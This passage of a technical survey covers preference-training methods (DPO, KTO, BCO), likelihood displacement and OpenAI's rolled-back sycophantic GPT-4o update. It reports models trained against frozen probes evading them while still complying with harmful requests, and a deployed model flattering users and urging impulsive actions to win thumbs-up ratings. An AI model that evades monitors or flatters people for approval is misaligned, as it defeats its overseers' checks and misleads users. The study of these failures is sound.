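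Other developers use DPO, which needs pairs but no reward model during training, though a reward model can still choose the pairs. For a Portuguese model, *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling 32 responses per prompt from the SFT model, then pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. SLiC-HF used its ranked summaries in a similar way. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Xu, Turki and colleagues apply DPO after SFT and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Their smaller model then goes through another stage based on a published charter of principles.

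Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) follows the InstructGPT design more closely. Training began with SFT on 9 million examples, continued with six stages of reinforcement learning for skills such as coding and web search, and finished with RLHF. The team put RLHF last because a policy can exploit a learned reward more easily than a program that checks answers, and a late stage gives it less time to do so. Instead of collecting new human rankings, they used an existing open Bradley–Terry reward model to score the policy's responses to about 76,000 prompts from Anthropic's dataset. They optimised the policy with GRPO instead of PPO and penalised long responses.

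This last stage raised Rufus-Air's win rate against an older GPT-4 model, as judged by another language model, from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests that the researchers monitored changed by at most 1.3 points, so there was little sign of an alignment tax. This result depended on the choice of prompts. Training on an unfiltered version of the same dataset noticeably weakened coding and instruction following, and training on a more varied dataset weakened scientific reasoning, apparently because the reward model could not score those responses reliably. Chang and colleagues also wanted this stage to make responses less harmful, but none of their benchmarks measures harmful content.

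## A toxicity classifier used to train Gemma 3 1B

A classifier can also choose the pairs of responses for DPO, which avoids the need for reinforcement learning. Wehner and Fritz (2025) did this with Gemma 3 1B in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, and the model's rate of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11%. In a second experiment, they trained the model on toxic comments and added a detector's output to the SFT loss as a penalty. Toxicity rose almost as much as it did without the penalty.

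### The text classifier and the probes

The prompts came from Civil Comments, a collection of about 2 million comments from online discussions. Wehner and Fritz kept only the comments labelled toxic and asked the model to respond to each. They started from the version of Gemma without alignment training, because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever gave toxic replies. DPO therefore didn't follow an SFT stage, and the study compares the two methods as alternatives.

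The first detector is a RoBERTa model that reads a reply and gives it a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Wehner and Fritz counted a reply as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. The second detector is a probe. As the model wrote a reply of up to 64 tokens, they recorded its activations at layer 20 and averaged them into one vector $h$. The probe turns this vector into a probability, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, with weights $w$ and $b$ learned from 500 replies. The labels for those replies came from the RoBERTa classifier, so the probe learned to predict that classifier's verdicts, including its mistakes. (The paper mentions 34 layers, but Gemma 3 1B has 26. The 4-billion-parameter version has 34, which leaves some doubt about the model's size.)

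The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. A detector scored the replies, and Wehner and Fritz paired the least toxic, as the preferred reply, with the most toxic, as the rejected one. They did this separately with three detectors: the text classifier, one probe, and the average of ten probes trained on different samples. They used 70% of the pairs for training.

### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

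Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the DPO loss from the first section's objective, a reward minus a KL penalty. For one prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, dividing that objective by $-\beta$ gives a quantity to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \right]$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$. The denominator then becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. These values don't sum to 1 over all responses, so the next step divides them by their sum, $Z(x)$, to get a proper distribution:

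$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, as the first section stated without proof.

PPO approaches this policy by sampling responses and scoring them. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the reward:

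$$r(x,y) = \beta \left[\, \log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ leaves the implicit reward, $\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log (\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. It is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference model to write the response, and negative when it is less likely. If $\hat{r}_w$ is the implicit reward of the preferred response $y_w$ and $\hat{r}_l$ that of the rejected response $y_l$, the DPO loss is

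$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat{r}_w - \hat{r}_l)$$

The first section's example has rewards of 1 for "yes", 0 for "no" and −1 for "idiot", with $\beta = 1$. The best policy's implicit rewards are then 0.86, −0.14 and −1.14. Each is 0.14 below the original reward, so the gaps between them are unchanged.

The gradient of the loss shows what DPO does with a pair:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(\hat{r}_l - \hat{r}_w) \left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \right]$$

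The bracketed term makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(\hat{r}_l - \hat{r}_w)$ starts at 0.5 for every pair because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. The factor drops to 0.12 once the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving this factor out could make the model degenerate.

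The classifier's scores are used only to determine which reply in each pair is preferred and which is rejected. This loss doesn't include the scores themselves, so a pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.05 counts the same as one with scores of 0.02 and 0.01.

Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model as the reference. If none is available, they first train a reference model on the preferred responses, to bring it closer to the model that generated the data. Wehner and Fritz needed this step less because their reference model had generated all the replies itself.

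### Sending the gradient through a probe

In the DPO runs, a probe only sorts replies. In the second experiment it is part of the loss. Wehner and Fritz trained the model to reproduce 10,000 toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity probability as a penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, p(h)$$

A developer might want this when training on an unfiltered scrape of social media, so that the model learns the information in it but not the abuse. The probe's weights stay frozen, and the gradient passes through the probe to the language model's weights.

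The derivative of $p$ with respect to $h$ is $p(1-p)\,w$, so the penalty pushes the activations in one fixed direction, opposite to $w$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the probe gives the text a 50% chance of being toxic but only about 0.01 when it gives a 99% chance, so the push is weakest on the clearest cases. A larger $\lambda$ could compensate, but Wehner and Fritz tried values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 with three ways of combining ten probes, and toxicity didn't fall steadily as $\lambda$ increased for any of the three.

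A more basic problem is that the penalty applies to the comments in the training data, not to the model's own replies. The SFT loss still trains the model to predict every insult in those comments. Training can reduce both parts of the loss by shifting the activations away from $w$ while the later layers still predict the same words.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a version that avoids some of these problems. At every step, the model writes new responses and the probe scores them. The loss is $\max(0, 1 + z)$, where $z$ is the probe's raw score and a positive score means harmful, so the gradient with respect to $z$ stays at full strength until $z$ falls below −1. A KL penalty on harmless conversations protects the model's other abilities.

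Even in this version, frozen probes were easy to evade. The models' activations crossed to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the models largely kept complying with harmful requests. Harmful compliance fell substantially when the researchers updated the probe after every step, using the current model's activations. The training included no examples of refusals, and the models rarely refused. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish".

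### Which differences exceed sampling error

Wehner and Fritz trained each model once and tested it on 100 held-out toxic comments. The table gives the standard error of each difference, assuming independent samples. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

| Comparison | Toxicity rates | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
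|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after DPO with the text classifier | 0.23 and 0.11 | 0.052 | 2.3 |
| Before and after DPO with one probe | 0.23 and 0.14 | 0.055 | 1.7 |
| Before and after DPO with ten probes | 0.23 and 0.15 | 0.055 | 1.4 |
| DPO with ten probes and with the text classifier | 0.15 and 0.11 | 0.047 | 0.8 |
| Before and after SFT on toxic comments | 0.22 and 0.38 | 0.064 | 2.5 |
| SFT without and with the probe penalty | 0.38 and 0.35 | 0.068 | 0.4 |

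Only the fall after DPO with the text classifier and the rise after ordinary SFT are distinguishable from chance. The rate also fell in the probe-based DPO runs, but those results are not conclusive by themselves. The probe penalty had no detectable effect on SFT. Confirming a difference of 0.03 at these rates would take about 2,000 prompts per model.

If all the models answered the same 100 comments, a prompt-by-prompt comparison could detect smaller differences, but the paper reports only totals. However, the standard errors leave out variation between training runs. In a side experiment, SFT without a penalty had a toxicity rate of 0.40 instead of 0.38, and the ten-probe setting 0.37 instead of 0.35. These shifts are about as large as the penalty's apparent benefit.

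The test also favours the text classifier, because the same RoBERTa model chose the DPO pairs and judged the final replies. The CRINGE experiments had this problem too, but Adolphs and colleagues repeated their test with a separate service. Wehner and Fritz expected the text classifier to do at least as well as the probes, since toxicity is easy to see in the text. They meant the experiment as a trial run for work on faults such as deception, which the text may not reveal.

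DPO had little effect on perplexity. It stayed around 37 on Wikipedia text and rose from 39 to 41 on toxic comments, as expected of a model that has become less likely to write them.

### Whether probes still detect toxicity

Training a model against a detector can make the detector useless. To check for this, Wehner and Fritz trained new probes on the activations of the finished models and measured the probes' AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The new probes reached 0.770 after DPO with the text classifier, 0.926 after DPO with one probe, and 0.992 after DPO with ten. After SFT, with or without the penalty, they all had an AUC above 0.95.

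Surprisingly, toxicity was hardest to detect in the model trained without a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to tell apart replies chosen by a probe gives the model an incentive to keep the features the probe uses. This explanation is doubtful because both kinds of DPO train only on text. The probe's score isn't part of the loss, so the probe can affect training only through its choice of replies.

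The gap may also be partly noise. If the AUC test used 100 replies, 11 of them toxic, the standard error of 0.770 would be about 0.09. Chance could then explain the difference from 0.926, but probably not the difference from 0.992.

### How both probabilities can fall

As the first section showed, a loss based on the gap between two responses can fall while both become less likely. The DPO loss also doesn't depend on which other responses gain the probability these two lose. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while assigning almost any probabilities to responses outside the dataset.

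This allows likelihood displacement, but the cause is that responses share weights. Suppose a model answers a question with "No", "Never" or "Yes". Each word's logit is a constant plus an activation $h$ times a number that measures how negative the word is: 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". In a real model, the activation and the number would be long vectors.

DPO now trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never" by changing $h$. Only a lower $h$ widens the gap between them, since "Never" has the larger number. The table shows the result after $h$ drops by 1, with $\beta = 1$.

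| Word | Number | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| Never (rejected) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −1.77 |
| Yes | −1 | 0.20 | 0.69 | +1.23 |

The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 because "No" is now eight times as likely as "Never", up from three times. But "Yes" has become the most likely answer. If DPO could have raised the logit for "No" by 1 and lowered the one for "Never" by 1 without affecting "Yes", the probability of "No" would have risen to 0.86.

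Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give the general condition. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, and let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the weights that the loss gives them. The preferred response's log-probability then changes at the rate

$$d_w \|s_w\|^2 - d_l \langle s_w, s_l \rangle$$

The first term is the direct push upwards. The second is a side effect of pushing the rejected response down, and it grows the more the two gradients have in common. At the start of the example, the gradients are 0.2 for "No" and 1.2 for "Never". DPO gives both responses the same weight. With that weight set to 1, the rate for "No" is 0.04 − 0.24 = −0.20, so its probability falls from the first step.

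### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Real models behave much like the example. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models to answer with single words and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained for "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, but most of the gain went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". Displacement also occurred in models trained without SFT.

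They then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliant answers. When both replies refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The training data contained nothing to encourage helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the fall.

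The models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals. DPO lowered the probability of one refusal to favour the other, but that probability went to compliant answers instead. Training only on pairs of compliant answers did similar damage.

Razin and colleagues devised a score to find harmful pairs in advance. They add up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each reply, giving $H_w$ for the preferred reply and $H_l$ for the rejected one, and compute

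$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

The score is the side effect minus the direct push, with the internal vectors used in place of the gradients. In tests on subsets of a large preference dataset, higher scores always went with larger falls in the preferred responses' probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the falls. For the refusal data, the researchers used a length-adjusted version of the score and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on those pairs raised the refusal rate.

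Wehner and Fritz reduced this risk by pairing the most and least toxic of five replies. Even so, if every reply had a 23% chance of being toxic, about 27% of the prompts would produce five harmless replies. The true share is probably higher, since some comments provoke more abuse than others. When all five were harmless, DPO lowered the probability of a harmless reply. The overall fall in toxicity suggests that this probability mostly didn't shift to toxic replies, but the paper doesn't report whether the preferred replies became more or less likely.

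### Remedies proposed in 2026

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT loss on the preferred response, as several methods did before 2026. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), such a term largely suppressed the decline, although the experiment had no comparison run without it. Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term kept refusals from falling but raised the refusal rate less than filtering the data did.

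Chen, Wu and colleagues keep the DPO loss but rescale its gradient during training, giving the rejected response less weight whenever the side effect might outweigh the direct push. *ACPO* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, constrains one side of the pair to keep the preferred response's reward from falling. In its comparison run, ordinary DPO ended with implicit rewards of about +2 for preferred responses and −25 for rejected ones. The preferred reward had fallen from an earlier peak, but it was still positive, meaning those responses were more likely than at the start, so this isn't displacement as Razin and colleagues use the term.

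Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty. If $t$ is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, the KL penalty for that response is proportional to $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. This does no harm when the penalty covers all responses, because the ratios can't all be below 1. But Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. If a response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy under that penalty cuts both the preferred and rejected responses to 37% of their reference probability or less. Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses $\frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced displacement and performed about as well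 as DPO.

*Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) adds a term that pulls the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses back towards their reference values. Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned base models from eight families on instructions, then trained them on safety preferences. DPO made the models much safer, but the models also refused more harmless requests, wrote worse answers, and became less likely to produce the preferred responses. Suan came close to DPO's safety without these problems. Razin and colleagues saw refusals fall rather than rise, so whether displacement makes a model more or less cautious depends on where the probability goes.

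Filtering out pairs of similar responses discards whatever the model could have learned from them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses these pairs. It makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update, so a change that lowers both probabilities doesn't count as progress.

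Nearly all of these papers report better results than DPO, but the methods' inventors ran most of the comparisons. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for the number of tests. Fixing displacement may therefore matter most for refusals and other cases where the lost probability can do harm.

### Rejected responses early and late in training

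The formula for the preferred response's log-probability describes a single moment in training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* follows the two parts of DPO's gradient through a whole run, using a method called endpoint probing, which is unrelated to probes that read activations. The researchers first train a model to the end and record its answers to held-out prompts (the endpoints). They then go back to earlier checkpoints and calculate whether each part of the gradient would have made those answers more or less likely.

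On prompts from a different dataset, the part for preferred responses at first moved the model towards its eventual answers, and the part for rejected responses moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. The pattern appeared in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B.

Moving away from the endpoints wasn't necessarily harmful. Removing the part for rejected responses early on, or the part for preferred responses later, lowered the model's win rate. The researchers conclude that each part restrains the other at a different stage.

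They also tested a schedule that starts with most of the weight on preferred responses and gradually shifts it to rejected ones. It gave higher average win rates than standard DPO for all the models they tried, over three runs each. Most remedies for displacement do the reverse and protect the preferred response throughout training. Late in this schedule, little weight is left to raise the preferred response's probability, and win rates don't show whether that probability has fallen.

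## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels as a training loss

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but chatbot users usually see one response, which they can rate thumbs-up or thumbs-down but most often don't rate at all. Two losses from 2024, KTO and Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), can train a model on these labels without pairing them. OpenAI instead turned thumbs data into a reward for reinforcement learning, and in April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

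### The KTO loss and its reference point

KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory, which describes how people value the outcome of a gamble. People compare the outcome with a reference point, care less about each extra dollar the further they are from that point, and feel losses more strongly than gains. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, gave a training loss a similar shape. For a response with implicit reward $\hat r$, the loss is

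$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \left(1 - \sigma(\hat r - z)\right) & \text{if the user liked the response} \\ \lambda_U \left(1 - \sigma(z - \hat r)\right) & \text{if the user disliked it} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are 1 by default. The reference point $z$ is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, so it grows as the policy moves away from that model. Suppose training raises the implicit reward of a liked response from 0 to 0.5, but changes the policy so much that $z$ also rises to 0.5. The loss is still 0.5, as it was at the start. To lower the loss on a liked response, training has to raise its implicit reward by more than it raises $z$.

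Computing $z$ exactly would require fresh samples from the policy, which is slow. Instead, the training program pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, so a question about coffee stains might go with a birthday poem. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, replaces a negative average with zero, and treats the result as a constant so that no gradient passes through it. This estimate is crude but seems to help. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the reference point, one model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 53.5% to 49.5%.

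Liked and disliked responses are rarely balanced in number, but the loss weights can correct for this. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the liked responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the disliked ones. With one liked response for every ten disliked, each liked response would count 10 to 15 times as much as a disliked one. They suggest that giving the disliked responses more total weight may work better for preventing toxic output.

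### KTO compared with DPO

For most of their experiments, the researchers split existing preference pairs into separate liked and disliked responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO after SFT did about as well as DPO after SFT on models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still outperformed its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded 90% of the liked responses.

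"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" also tests KTO with only one response per prompt, as in real thumbs data. Mistral-7B trained this way beat the human-written targets in 63% of comparisons, against 60% when trained with DPO on full pairs. The margins of error were almost 4 points each, so the two methods performed about equally, although KTO used 72% less data.

KTO also depended less on SFT than DPO did. Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. Without SFT, DPO made the models ramble and invent entire conversations.

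DPO and KTO also differ when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and the reference model is three times as likely to write B. The best policy under the DPO loss multiplies the odds of A against B by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ the multiplier is 1.5, so the policy still writes B twice as often as A. KTO moves the policy towards A in this case. But with the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO multiplier is about 58, so DPO would rarely favour the less popular response unless opinion was almost evenly split.

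### The language model as a classifier

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the language model as a classifier of thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Its logit for a response is the implicit reward, so $\sigma(\hat r)$ is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up. The reference model is frozen, so training the classifier changes only the language model's probabilities.

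For a liked response with implicit reward $\hat r_w$ and a disliked one with $\hat r_l$, the binary cross-entropy is

$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w) - \log \sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

This is always larger than the DPO loss for the same two responses. To prove it, write each sigmoid as $\sigma(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$ and multiply two of them:

$$\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a} + e^{-b} + e^{-(a+b)}} < \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a+b)}} = \sigma(a+b)$$

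The inequality holds because $e^{-a}$ and $e^{-b}$ are positive, and removing them makes the denominator smaller. Setting $a = \hat r_w$ and $b = -\hat r_l$ and taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

$$-\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) < -\log \sigma(\hat r_w) - \log \sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

The left side is the DPO loss. Reducing the cross-entropy to some value therefore guarantees that the DPO loss is below that value, but the policy that minimises one does not necessarily minimise the other.

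### The reward shift

The bound can be loose. If the implicit rewards are 3 for the liked response and 1 for the disliked one, the DPO loss is 0.127, but the cross-entropy is 1.362. Nearly all of the cross-entropy comes from the disliked response, because its positive reward makes the classifier predict that the user liked it.

Jung and colleagues subtract a constant $\delta$ from both rewards before computing the cross-entropy. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the rewards, so it stays the same and the bound still holds. With $\delta = 2$, the rewards become 1 and −1, and the cross-entropy falls to 0.627. The extra terms in the denominator are now $e^{-(\hat r_w - \delta)} + e^{\hat r_l - \delta}$, and their sum is smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between the two rewards. Thumbs data have no pairs, so BCO sets $\delta$ halfway between the average rewards of liked and disliked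 responses, smoothed over recent batches.

The correct shift is often negative. The average implicit reward of the reference model's responses is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is negative once the policy differs from the reference model. KTO replaces any negative reference point with zero, and Jung and colleagues argue that this keeps the policy too close to the reference model. In their KTO runs, the reference point dropped to zero early and stayed there.

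A negative shift makes BCO match DPO more closely, but it also weakens BCO's correction of likelihood displacement. If the liked and disliked responses have rewards of −1 and −3, the liked response has already become less likely than it was under the reference model. Without a shift, the cross-entropy pushes its reward up with strength 0.73. With $\delta = -2$, that strength drops to 0.27 because the classifier already labels the response correctly.

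KTO and BCO also treat surprising labels differently. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the reward of a liked response, depending on how far that reward is from KTO's reference point or BCO's shift.

| Loss | 4 below | Equal | 4 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| BCO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

KTO gives almost no weight to a liked response that the policy has made much less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabelled data, but acknowledge that it can also discard hard examples that the model needs. BCO gives these responses the most weight, so a careless thumbs-up has more influence on training.

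### Liked and disliked responses to different prompts

The cross-entropy is the sum of two separate averages, one over liked responses and one over disliked ones. It doesn't need pairs, but its link to DPO requires liked and disliked responses to come from the same mix of prompts. Real feedback seldom meets this condition, because people rate some kinds of conversation more favorably than others. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that heart-shaped "Love" reactions on Meta's chatbot cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

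Suppose users rate 100 birthday poems and 100 answers about tax, and they like 80 of the poems and 20 of the tax answers. The training data then consist mostly of poems to imitate and tax answers to avoid, with few examples of a good tax answer.

The 2024 version of BCO corrected for this with a second small classifier that takes only the prompt as input. The classifier estimates the probability $p$ that a prompt comes from the liked set, and BCO weights each disliked response by $p/(1-p)$. In the example, $p$ is 0.8 for poems and 0.2 for tax questions, so a disliked poem counts 4 times and a disliked tax answer 0.25 times. The 20 disliked poems now count as 80 and the 80 disliked tax answers as 20, which matches the liked set. The drawback is that 20 ratings now account for most of the total weight on the disliked side.

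Jung and colleagues published a revised version in July 2025 that omits this step. The step was less necessary in that version's experiments because they used datasets with two responses to every prompt.

### How BCO performed

The published experiments cover four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. Jung and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses, then applied DPO, KTO, plain cross-entropy or BCO. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' responses with the preferred responses in the test data.

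On two datasets of preference pairs, plain cross-entropy always beat SFT alone but generally did worse than DPO. Adding the reward shift closed most of the gap with DPO. KTO usually performed between SFT and DPO.

Annotators had scored each response in a third dataset, HelpSteer2, for helpfulness on a five-point scale. A score of 4 became a thumbs-up and a score of 3 or lower became a thumbs-down, so about 39% of the labels were positive. BCO beat DPO on all four models. The researchers then used the same data to train two models that already followed instructions, and tested them on two chat benchmarks scored as win rates in percent.

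| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

The Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about 2 points either way, so BCO's lead over DPO there could be due to chance. All three methods slightly lowered the Qwen model's AlpacaEval score.

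The comparison is probably unfair to KTO. Jung and colleagues used the same training settings for every method, including a learning rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend ten times that for KTO, because its rewards tend to be smaller. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried replacing KTO's sigmoid with its logarithm, which makes KTO much more like BCO, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. The two groups used different models and tests, so it is unclear which shape of loss is better.

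Jung and colleagues acknowledge that none of these labels came from people clicking a thumb in a real product. Researchers have continued to build on this kind of label. *MR-Align* (2025) adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses yes-or-no labels to fit a model to individual users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

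OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with SFT on responses written by people or existing models, and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. In April 2025 it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI hasn't said how it turned the ratings into a reward, and nothing suggests that it used KTO or BCO.

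The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the updated model had flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

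OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". A simple example shows how this could happen without any change to the primary signal itself. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply earns 1.0 from the primary reward and 0.2 from the thumbs reward, and a flattering reply earns 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has half the weight of the primary one, the honest reply wins by 1.10 to 0.85. At equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 1.3 to 1.2. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own.)

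### Why the tests missed the flattery

The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests before launch, but none of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares it with the old one. Such tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, so if the thumbs reward had taught the model to flatter, those ratings would have made the flattery look like an improvement.

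Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about that period. According to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

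### How much is known about the cause

OpenAI confirmed that the update included a thumbs reward and that the new model was more sycophantic, but it has not established that the reward caused the sycophancy. It calls its explanation an early assessment, and writes that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. It has not published a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward. The rollback doesn't isolate the reward's effect either, because it removed every change at once.

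In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI is more direct about feedback and blames too much focus on short-term reactions. But it also describes thumbs data as a normal part of its training, while in the later account it describes an additional reward introduced with this update. The two statements don't show how much OpenAI's use of thumbs data had increased.

Some of the trouble may have started earlier. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times article, dates one of the first signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

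### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted more.

For GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, OpenAI went further and changed the training. It scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI had linked the earlier problem to one learned reward, and it responded with another that specifically targeted sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances.

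### A controlled test at Meta

Meta's experiment with Love reactions gives clearer evidence about cause, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to user feedback. They first trained a classifier with binary cross-entropy to predict whether a response would get a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of responses get one, so they raised the share to 10% in the million training examples. They then used the classifier's score as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

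| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

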